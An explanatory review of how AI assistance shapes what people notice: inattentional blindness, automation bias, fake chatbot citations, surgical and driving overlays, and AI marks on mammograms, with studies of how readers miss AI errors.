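# How AI assistance affects what users notice and whether they catch its errors and biases

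## How people miss what is in plain view

AI tools now draft text, mark suspicious areas on medical scans, write code and recommend decisions, and the people who use them are usually responsible for catching the mistakes. Some of the evidence on whether they can do so is much older than chatbots. Psychologists found that people overlook large objects in plain sight while busy with something else, and that operators of a reliable machine monitor it less and less.

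Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, came to the problem through his own mistake. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese business newspaper, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked every one, and he revised the commentary several times. He still missed a fake reference that the chatbot had added, though it was in plain view in his reference list, until an editor at the journal queried it.

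Topaz went on to lead a screening of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. In the first seven weeks of that year, one in every 277 papers indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical research, contained a fabricated reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. The count is not exact, since Topaz puts his screening system's accuracy at 91%. He says the hardest part of the work is telling deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Some of those authors may have known what they were submitting, but Topaz did not, even though he had checked.

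### Inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected thing while paying attention to something else. In experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, the psychologists who coined the term, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. After a few rounds, a second object appeared along with the cross. Between 25% and 75% of people typically miss it. In a famous 1999 video by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, a person in a gorilla suit walks through the scene while viewers count how often the players in white shirts pass a basketball. About half of the viewers do not notice the gorilla.

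Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training who tried the same task, although the radiologists were far better at finding nodules. An eye tracker showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Researchers call this a look-but-fail-to-see error, in which a person looks at an object or passage but does not recognise or report it.

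Williams and colleagues ran a study closer to practice than the one with the gorilla, using abnormalities that real patients have. They asked 50 radiologists to screen chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where someone screening for lung nodules has little reason to look.

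### When a miss counts as inattentional blindness

Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers of this kind and found that most of them do not settle whether the misses were inattentional blindness at all. They set three conditions for a true test:

- The object is wholly unexpected. If a study contains several surprises, only the earliest one that a person notices counts, because after that the person is on the lookout.
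- People can do the main task without detecting the object. A radiologist told to find fractures "and anything else odd" has reason to look for anything odd.
- The researchers measure noticing directly, by asking or by recording an action that plainly reveals it. Eye movements will not do, since people look straight at things they never report.

These conditions are hard to meet outside the laboratory. De Cassai and colleagues hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported it. But the instructions had asked them to highlight remarkable findings, so they had reason to expect some sort of abnormality. The use of a breast mass in the Williams study has a similar weakness. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of how clinicians look at scans, notes that radiologists train to find problems other than the one the patient came in for,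 and may have set search routines for them. The gorilla study by Drew and colleagues is stronger than most. The only fault Hults and colleagues list is that the paper does not specify which answers counted as noticing.

The same conditions apply to text. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) had physicians interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a deliberately misplaced medical finding or a line inserted from the television series *Doctor Who*. The misplaced finding was relevant to the physicians' task, but the quotation was much more like the gorilla in inattentional blindness experiments, which is unrelated to what viewers are asked to do.

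Someone whose job is to check an AI tool's output knows that it may contain errors, and finding them is all or part of the task. Hults and colleagues would class a miss under those circumstances as a failure of divided attention, because the person is deliberately giving some attention to possible errors while also reading for sense, meeting a deadline or treating a patient. Topaz is an example, since he was looking for an invented reference. The strict case arises in fewer situations. A doctor who asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a letter and overlooks a changed dosage comes close to it, because nothing in the request gave her a reason to think about dosages.

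The label matters to whoever has to choose a remedy, though not to the patient. People differ measurably in how well they divide their attention. Among airport baggage screeners, more conscientious staff miss fewer items, and scores on vigilance tests correlate with finding a second target after the first. An employer can select for such traits and perhaps train them, although the benefits of training tend to be limited to material similar to what people practised on. Hults and colleagues see little hope in selection if the object is truly unexpected. They suggest a further review by somebody with a different goal, for whom the object would be relevant or at least conceivable.

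A study of brain scans shows how much a goal can change what people notice. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

### Who notices, and what they notice

People are much more likely to notice an unexpected object when it resembles what they are attending to. People who track black shapes on a screen and ignore white ones notice an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the reverse is true when they track white shapes. About 30% of people in one such task missed a red cross, despite its striking colour. More people also miss the unexpected object when experimenters make the main task harder without changing the display. Pedestrians talking on a mobile phone are likewise especially likely to miss a clown on a unicycle.

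Standard measures of cognitive ability, by contrast, predict very little about who notices. Simons and colleagues pooled 38 articles with 74 separate samples and found little evidence that working memory, fluid intelligence or the ability to resist distraction separates those who notice from those who do not. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* (Kreitz, Furley and colleagues, 2015) reports earlier experiments with still and moving displays, in which the unexpected object appeared near the focus of attention or away from it. Working memory predicted noticing in one of the four combinations, and only weakly. Because the evidence comes from many small studies, it does not prove that no relationship exists. *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities* (Frischkorn, 2024) attributes the inconsistent results largely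 to small samples and varying methods, and recommends a more ambitious registered study by Simons and three co-workers.

Expertise can help people notice the unexpected, but it can also make them miss it. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees but only a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. When medical students and qualified anaesthetists watched a video of an operation, 83% of the students noticed the patient's head move, compared with 42% of the anaesthetists. Perhaps the anaesthetists had learnt to focus so closely on the signs that usually matter that they missed others. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites work in which skilled basketball players spot the gorilla more often than novices, but the paper's subtitle reads "expertise can increase inattentional blindness". Most of the medical studies are too small to settle the question.

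A more basic doubt is whether people who say they noticed nothing really saw nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 25,000 people in total. The first repeated the cross task with a red line as the surprise, and about 29% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these people that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of this group, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger repeat, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

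To explain this the researchers used signal detection theory, a standard tool for separating what an observer can perceive from what the observer is willing to report. Discriminability, written d′, measures how well someone can tell cases with a signal from cases without one. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the person requires before answering "yes", and a value above zero means a leaning towards "no". Let H be the share of "yes" answers when the object was there and F the share when it was not, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

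d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

As far as Nartker and colleagues know, earlier studies had no value for F because the experimenters showed every participant the unexpected object. Nartker and colleagues showed some participants no object and asked them the same question. In their experiment with 8,069 people, H was 0.71 and F was 0.073 after a small correction. The z values are 0.55 and −1.45, which give a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.45. The positive c means that people were biased toward saying they had noticed nothing. They may doubt what they saw, or fear that mentioning it will make them look inattentive to their task.

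So some apparent blindness is caution in reporting, which instructions might change. But people who denied noticing anything in that same experiment showed little sensitivity to the object's colour (d′ = 0.12) or shape (d′ = 0.23), and they could not say where it had been. The results pool each group as if it were one observer, so they cannot show which individuals saw something. A journal reviewer of Nartker and colleagues' paper called its conclusion "modest but important", which seems fair. The conclusion does not suggest that a user who overlooks an AI error has actually seen it.

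### Other ways of missing an error

Two related terms describe ways of missing things that need not be surprising. Change blindness is failing to notice that something in a scene has changed, even though both versions were fully visible. An author makes a similar mistake when they reread an AI-edited draft and don't see that a "not" has been removed. Satisfaction of search is the tendency to stop looking, or to look less well, after finding one problem, and so to miss a second one in the same image.

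The terms "automation bias" and "complacency" come from research on cockpits and control rooms. Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. It leads to omission errors and commission errors. Suppose a program draws boxes around suspicious spots on chest X-rays. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the program drew no box around it makes an omission error. She makes a commission error if she orders a biopsy of a harmless scar because the program drew a box around it, even though older images on the same screen show the scar unchanged for ten years. Complacency concerns how people monitor a system rather than what they conclude from it. Complacent users check the system less often or less thoroughly than the risk of error warrants, though they can do so for years without harm.

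These labels overlap in practice. A radiologist may miss an unmarked tumour because she skipped that part of the image, because the boxes elsewhere held her attention, as overlays can hold a surgeon's, or because tumours are rare and people miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). The hospital's records would show the same missed tumour in each case.

### Four steps to catching an error

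We can tell such cases apart more easily by asking which of four steps failed. To catch a mistake in AI output, a user has to check the output, attend to the part that contains the error, recognise it as an error, and act by correcting it, rejecting the output or raising the alarm.

Each step works only on what the steps before it have let through, so the chances multiply. With invented numbers:

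| Step | Chance of success, given the earlier steps | Errors still on course to be caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user checks the output | 0.8 | 80 |
| Attention reaches the error | 0.7 | 56 |
| The user recognises it | 0.6 | 34 |
| The user acts | 0.9 | 30 |

The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, is about 0.30, so about 70 errors in 100 get through even though no single step in the table looks disastrous. Improving any one step can raise the total only so far. A rule that made everybody check everything would raise it only to about 0.38, and even perfect performance on the other three steps would leave it at 0.6 if recognition did not improve. In practice, the steps also interact. A box on a scan may draw attention to one error and away from another, so a gain at one step can cause a loss at another.

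Published cases show that errors get through at different points. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes one such case, a commentary by two Israeli scientists that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The scientists had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of database numbers into formatted references, and most of the dozen or more references could not be traced. They admitted that they had not checked the result before submitting it, which is enough to explain why they missed the errors without a theory of attention.

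Inattention more likely explains why reviewers missed a reference to "John Doe and Jane Smith" in a paper that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted for 2025. At least three reviewers assess each submission there. A reviewer who read that line would probably have questioned it, so most likely none of them read it. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company GPTZero found the reference along with roughly 100 or more other invented citations in 51 papers. GPTZero sells a citation checker and was using the count to advertise it. Topaz certainly checked, but it is unclear from his account whether he skipped the invented reference or read it and found it convincing.

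People can also notice an error and leave it in. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of tissue from a patient's lungs next to a ruler whose numbers were in a nonsensical order. The authors had used an AI tool to move the ruler. After the journal retracted the paper, they told Futurism (*New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper Because Photo of Patient's Insides*) that they could very easily have corrected the numbers with AI but chose not to, to keep the picture authentic. If that is true, they saw that the numbers were garbled and left them that way. But they may have come up with this explanation afterwards.

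In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality, which gave participants reason to look further, so the study did not test inattentional blindness.

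Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. Of those who missed a defect, some made only generic checks, some never ran a test that could have exposed it, and some misread the evidence in front of them. Success varied widely with the type of error, from 75% of the defects in a task about billing to 8% in a task about conflicts. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

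Participants who met a silent defect immediately after a visible failure caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These numbers are small, different tasks appeared in different positions, and across the whole experiment silent defects were no easier to catch after a visible failure than before one. But the gap persisted when the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task. Someone checking for errors expects to find them, unlike a viewer counting basketball passes. If the gap holds up in larger samples, that expectation may fade after a single correct task.

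## Augmented-reality overlays and unexpected events

Augmented reality (AR) places computer-generated images over a person's view of the real world. A surgeon steering a camera through a patient's sinuses may see the carotid artery outlined on the screen, and a driver may see a message that seems to float above the road. AR is well suited to testing the second of the four steps, whether users attend to the problem, because researchers can leave an object in view and count how many people notice it with and without the overlay.

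An overlay can improve performance on the task it guides while making people less likely to notice anything else. It draws attention to the path or object it highlights. It may also cover part of the scene or compete with it for attention. *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* reports that two visual tasks interfere with each other when they share the same space. The overlay may also add work, because users have to interpret it and sometimes manage the equipment that displays it.

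Most of the evidence comes from displays without AI. The surgical overlays showed anatomy prepared in advance from scans, and the aircraft and car displays showed flight symbols or text. This evidence is still relevant to AI tools because an AI mark also draws people's attention to one part of the view.

### Four experiments on surgical overlays

Benjamin Dixon and colleagues asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target in a model cadaver. Some saw only the ordinary camera picture, while others also saw outlines of hidden structures such as the optic nerves. The researchers had put two surprises in the cadaver, a loose screw and an optic nerve draped into the sinus, without telling the participants. The overlay group navigated more accurately. But only one of the 15 in that group noticed either surprise, compared with 12 of the 17 without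 the overlay, according to Hults and colleagues.

In that experiment, only the overlay group had the extra navigation information. Dixon's team therefore ran a second experiment that gave the information to all 50 participants, who were experienced in endoscopy. Half saw it over the camera picture and half on a separate monitor. The overlay group navigated no better than the monitor group, so the earlier gain in accuracy may have come from the information rather than from laying it over the picture.

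Marcus, Pratt and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in surgery*, compared more designs. Fifty novices, in five groups of ten, searched for an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) in a model head. One group had no guidance, and one had three views of the brain on a separate screen. The other three had a solid overlay, a wire-mesh overlay, or a partly transparent one that appeared on demand. Every form of guidance made people faster and shortened the path of their tools. The unexpected object was a surgical clip.

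Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid overlay. A swab lay at the edge of the scene and a suture in the centre. About half of the participants had to count the movements of two instruments, while the others only watched.

| Experiment | Object noticed | Without an overlay | With an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
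| Dixon, first | Screw or optic nerve | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, second | Screw | 15 of 25 (guidance on a separate monitor) | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon, second | Optic nerve | 0 of 25 (guidance on a separate monitor) | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus | Clip | 9 of 10 with no guidance; 4 of 10 with a separate screen | Solid 2 of 10; mesh 4 of 10; on demand 4 of 10 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Suture | 22 of 24 | 44 of 49 |

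*Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* (2022), a systematic review, suggests showing the guidance beside the surgeon's view instead of on top of it, because an overlay can distract from important events even when it lines up perfectly with the body. The experiments give this idea only weak support. In the Marcus experiment, people with a separate screen missed the clip as often as people with a mesh overlay. In Dixon's second experiment, 15 of 25 people noticed the screw with a separate monitor, compared with 8 of 25 with the overlay, but the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 on an exact test of the counts).

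Marcus and colleagues also conclude that the mesh and on-demand overlays reduced the problem compared with the solid one, but this is based on just two more people noticing the clip in each group of ten. The evidence for a difference between guidance and no guidance is much stronger. With guidance, 14 of 40 people noticed the clip, compared with 9 of 10 without it. Attention may not be the only cause, because people with guidance finished sooner and moved their tools less, so they may have had less time to see the clip.

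### How well the experiments meet the strict definition

Hults and colleagues doubt that these experiments measured inattentional blindness cleanly. One reason is that three of the four presented two unexpected objects at once, and none of those three papers gives separate figures for the object each person noticed first.

This matters less for Dixon's first experiment than for the others. Seven people without the overlay noticed the screw, seven noticed the nerve and 12 noticed at least one of them, so only two noticed both. Counting everyone who noticed at least one object also avoids the problem, because no earlier surprise could have alerted them to the first one they noticed. In the Hughes-Hallett experiment, about nine in ten participants saw the suture, so many of those who later saw the swab may already have been looking for unexpected objects.

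The scoring is also unclear. Dixon's team asked four questions, from whether participants had noticed anything unusual to whether they had noticed a screw. In the first experiment, only four of the 32 participants reported anything unusual when asked the open question. Many more said yes to the specific ones, and the paper does not specify which answer counted. Naming the screw may help people remember seeing it, but it may also lead them to say they saw it when they didn't. Every cadaver contained a screw, so Dixon's team could not measure how often people falsely said yes. The Marcus paper says only that the researchers prompted participants.

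Loose scoring alone would not produce a difference between groups that answered the same questions. Chance is also a poor explanation for Dixon's first result, despite the small sample. If the overlay had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 1 of 15 against 12 of 17 would occur about three times in 10,000. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the experiments had too few people at each level of training to show whether experience protects against it.

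The displaced optic nerve also complicates the interpretation, because sinus surgeons have good reason to watch for one even when their instructions mention only navigation. The screw is closer to a true surprise. A cautious reading is that guidance made people miss things in plain view, and that some of those misses were probably inattentional blindness.

### Whether extra load explains the misses

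Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found that the overlay made almost no difference to what people noticed, but the counting task had a large effect. Only 3 of the 39 people who were counting noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who were just watching. Most people noticed the suture in the centre, whether they were counting (35 of 39) or just watching (31 of 34).

They argue that overlays looked harmful in earlier experiments because using them was more work. Dixon's participants had to keep a tracked probe and a reference frame in a camera's line of sight, while people watching a video had nothing to hold. Their explanation fits the laboratory finding that people miss more when the main task is harder.

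However, the null result is only weak evidence that overlays don't reduce noticing. So few of the people who were counting noticed the swab that an overlay had little room to lower the number, and so many people noticed the suture that there were few misses to explain. With an overlay, 24% noticed the swab, compared with 29% without one, but with groups of this size, the data are compatible with a drop of 20 percentage points or more.

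Guidance may also make surgery feel easier. In *The effect of augmented real‐time image guidance on task workload* (Dixon, Chan and colleagues, 2012), eight trainees operated on one side of a cadaver's sinuses in the usual way and on the other with live guidance and proximity alerts. They reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration with the guidance. They complained about keeping the tracking equipment in line of sight, but the team largely fixed this during the study. Eight people's ratings are not conclusive, and the system differed from the later ones. Still, if guidance lowers the effort people feel, added load is unlikely to be the whole reason they miss things.

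A better explanation may be that people who follow guidance have less need to search the scene. A surgeon without outlines has to study the anatomy to find the way, and may come across a screw in the process. If so, outlines make the task easier by letting the surgeon do it well while looking at much less, which also removes the chance to notice something else.

*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis at Flinders University, supports this account. In its three experiments, people searched for targets with or without visual cues. Informative cues consistently drew attention to themselves and made people worse at finding uncued targets. Uninformative cues added clutter but did not cause consistent harm. In the last experiment, which used virtual reality, results with uninformative cues were closer to results with no cues. This could also explain the Hughes-Hallett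 result. An overlay on a video gives no useful direction to someone who is only watching or counting, so they have little reason to follow it.

### Head-up displays in aircraft and cars

Pilots had the same problem earlier with head-up displays, which put flight information in their forward view so that they need not look down at the instruments. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) describes a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center in which pilots took longer to respond to an aircraft taxiing onto their runway when they used a head-up display, and two of the eight never saw the aircraft. The head-up and head-down instruments also differed in format, which could also explain the results. Wickens and Long later showed pilots identical symbols in both positions in a high-fidelity simulator, and pilots were again slower to respond to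 the unexpected aircraft with the head-up display.

What the display shows also affects whether pilots notice unexpected events. Symbols that line up with something real, such as an outline around the actual runway, seem to help because attending to the symbol also means attending to the runway. A tunnel drawn in the sky for the pilot to fly through seems to make pilots miss more, because it is compelling to follow but lines up with nothing in the real scene. Wickens and Alexander likewise found that pilots with head-mounted displays kept closer to their flight path but were more likely to miss critical unexpected events.

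De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard found that drivers can miss even things they know to look for, whereas according to the aviation research, the problem arises only when an event is truly unexpected. They had 24 people follow a car at 35 miles per hour on a closed road while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. The drivers also had to call out when they saw the lead car's brake light, a child-sized mannequin or a small grey target by the roadside. The drivers had practised with all of these on the first lap, so the study tested divided attention.

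Drivers missed 60 of the 576 objects or called them out too late, and 21 of the 24 drivers did so at least once. The odds of detecting an object were 3.0 times higher with no text than with one-line messages, and 5.4 times higher than with three-line messages. For example, if drivers detected 97 of 100 objects with no text, they would detect about 86 with three-line messages. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 5.4 figure runs from 2.0 to 15.0), and the differences between message lengths could be due to chance. Where the researchers could measure distance, drivers detected objects from an average of 151 feet away with no text and 114 feet away with three-line messages, a difference of about 0.7 seconds at the speed they were driving.

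Drivers missed objects even in the centre of their view. The odds of detecting the mannequin at the roadside were 22 times those of detecting the brake light straight ahead, though the light stayed on for only two seconds. The authors classed a miss as inattentional blindness if the driver's eyes had rested on the object, but this is better described as a look-but-fail-to-see error. They compared reading with not reading, rather than a head-up display with a phone or dashboard screen. The result therefore shows how much reading messages while driving impairs detection, but not how much of that impairment comes from putting the messages on the windscreen.

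Load may matter more on a busy street than on a track with one other car. *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency* describes the display as extra visual input that can overload drivers in complex scenes, and sooner if they have less working memory. This pattern is typical of divided attention rather than inattentional blindness.

Overlays can also mark the hazard itself, but reviewers give conflicting accounts of the effect. Hults and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues as finding that drivers with an AR head-up display are less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite what appears to be the same study, along with another, as finding that boxes around pedestrians or a braking car make drivers less likely to miss them. Both findings could be true if the boxes help drivers see the hazards they surround but make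 other hazards easier to miss.

### Headsets, phones and glasses that use AI

Few experiments have tested this trade-off with overlays that an AI system generates as the user moves. The closest evidence comes from *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), in which people with low vision spent a week using NavSight, a phone app that highlights outdoor hazards, presumably by computer vision. Three participants said that watching the screen made them less aware of hazards the app had not highlighted. One said she could not see bicycles approaching from the side while she focused on the phone. Five rated the app as less distracting as the week went on, and six suggested moving it to a wearable display such as smart glasses. Glasses would free users' hands and spare them from looking down, but research on head-up displays gives little reason to expect glasses to restore attention to unmarked hazards. The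 findings are also self-reported, and participants could not report hazards they never noticed.

*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, concludes that existing work on mobility does not yet provide a unified safety protocol. It recommends that developers report missed hazards, false alarms and distraction by the display separately, and test whether feedback changes the wearer's awareness of surrounding hazards. Detection accuracy alone would not reveal that effect, because glasses that correctly mark 95% of hazards could still leave the wearer less likely to see the other 5%.

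Some researchers hope to manage the problem with software. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) uses eye movements to model a rescuer's awareness during AR-guided resuscitation, when the rescuer may also need to respond to something happening nearby. Eye movements are an imperfect guide to awareness because people often look directly at things without noticing them. The system in *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (2026) uses AI to recognise surgical tools and detect when virtual content covers them. This could prevent an overlay from hiding a tool that the surgeon needs, but it would not protect the surgeon's view of other objects, such as a loose screw.

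## AI marks on medical images and where readers look

Most of the surgical and driving overlays showed correct information. AI marks on medical images are less reliable, because the software sometimes marks healthy tissue or leaves a cancer unmarked. Several research teams have used eye trackers to record how readers, the clinicians who interpret the images, search them when the marks are shown. Much of this work uses mammograms (breast X-rays).

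### How marks change a search

The software scores each suspicious region of a mammogram, typically on a scale up to 100, where a higher score means cancer is more likely. It then marks every region that scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold marks more cancers but also more healthy breasts. Some products show the marks as soon as the image opens, while others hold them back until the reader has searched alone. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, point out that holding the marks back preserves the reader's usual search, whereas showing them at once may change it from the start.

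Researchers classify missed lesions by whether the reader looked at them and for how long. In a search error, the reader never looks at the lesion. In a recognition error, the reader looks too briefly to recognize it. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for some time but judges it harmless. A mark can prevent a search error by drawing the reader's eyes to the lesion, and it can prevent the other two by giving the reader a reason to look longer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites reviews of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. In 16% to 27% of these cases, the earlier images already showed signs of an abnormality, so readers have room to improve.

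The absence of a mark is also evidence about whether a woman has cancer. Suppose that 7 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that the software marks 90% of the cancers and 30% of the healthy women's mammograms. Of the roughly 696 women without a mark, on average fewer than one has cancer. A reader who worries less about unmarked images is therefore responding to a real difference in risk. But she may search too little to find the rare cancer that the software missed, or notice it and wrongly decide that it isn't cancer.

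### Better accuracy with a narrower search

For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Each radiologist read with and without AI. Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. The area under the curve is the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without.

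| Measure | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Time before the eyes first reached the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |

With AI, the radiologists spent about a second longer looking at lesions, and their fixations covered about a seventh less of the breast. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot, and the team counted everything within 2.5 degrees of that spot as covered.

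The radiologists did not look at the lesions any sooner with the AI marks. One likely reason is that they switched the marks on themselves and, according to *Sharper Screening*, tended to look over more of the breast first. The rates of search, recognition and decision errors did not differ significantly either. The study gives good evidence that AI made the readings more accurate, but it does not show which kind of error the AI prevented.

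In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers said that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and high scores made them look again. She acknowledged that relying too much on a wrong suggestion could lead to missed cancers, but considered the risk relatively low because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. Her argument addresses how often the AI is wrong, but not how badly readers do when it is. The averages in her study combine cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong, so readers could have done much worse on a few cancers the AI missed and still improved overall.

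### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers on a set of mammograms chosen to include many AI errors. Ten readers from the UK's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again with AI six weeks later. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 cases without cancer. It marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100.

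On the 14 cancer cases that the AI had missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader found five or six cancers instead of 10. On the cases that the AI had falsely marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer healthy women for further tests even though the marks were on the screen.

The eye tracker showed smaller changes. On the missed cancers, readers' fixation rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but sources disagree about which cases this applies to. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers, while the abstract by Taib and colleagues and Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) report it for the falsely marked cases. Hall quotes the study's authors as describing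 a quicker, more superficial review of false marks. Readers' fixations did not change when the AI marked a real cancer.

### Whether fewer fixations can explain the loss

A drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second is about 6%, or less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. If every fixation had the same independent chance of revealing the cancer, 6% fewer fixations would lower sensitivity only from 71% to about 69%. The drop could matter more if the lost fixations would have landed on the cancer, which is possible because no mark drew readers' eyes there. But the fixation rate does not show where readers looked.

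Deference probably explains part of the loss. A reader may notice a faint density, see that the AI has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. This decision error would hardly change the number of fixations. Radiologists have deferred to AI in other tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which wrong category suggestions misled even very experienced readers.

A general reluctance to recall women may also have contributed. If the readers had simply followed the AI, they would have recalled more of the healthy women with false marks, but they recalled fewer. As a rough calculation, take the medians as proportions and treat the 28 cases that the AI got wrong as one set. The criterion, c, then moves from −0.68 without AI to 0 with it, from a clear leaning towards recall to no leaning at all. Discriminability also falls, from −0.25 to −0.56. (Both values are negative because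 the readers recalled a larger share of these healthy women than of the women with cancer.)

The low scores on some false marks may have caused this reluctance by reassuring readers. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

The order of the readings is another possible cause. Everyone read without AI first, and the study had no comparison group that read the cases twice without AI. Readers might have become more cautious about recalls the second time even without AI. Still, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern in another set with many cancers, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut reading time by 38%.

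The study gives good reason to think that experienced readers can miss cancers they would otherwise find, but 32 percentage points is not a reliable estimate of the size of this effect in a clinic. The study had only ten readers, who had little experience with AI and all used one company's software. Two-thirds of the cases had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in routine screening.

The readers' resistance to false marks may not carry over to other tasks either. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked something. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

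### Chest X-rays and colonoscopy

Marks can lead readers to search more of an image. Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew boxes to imitate an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists these figures. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. The radiologists also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

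Gommers and colleagues found the opposite for coverage. The order of the readings may explain some of the difference, because these radiologists always read the images with boxes first and may have read faster when they saw the same images again. The boxes were also visible from the start. In an older eye-tracking study of CT scans of the colon, marks similarly drew attention to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015).

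The three radiologists reacted very differently when a lesion had no box. One found 8 of 12 such lesions when reading without boxes, but only 2 when boxes were in use. The other two did slightly better with boxes, going from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7.

The radiologist who did worse had agreed with the boxes on about 95% of all images. With boxes, this radiologist's sensitivity was 80.8% and specificity 81.7%, almost the same as the boxes' own figures. Both were higher than without boxes, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen an improvement without noticing that the radiologist had almost stopped catching the AI's misses. The result shows that this can happen, but one reader and 12 images are too few to estimate how often.

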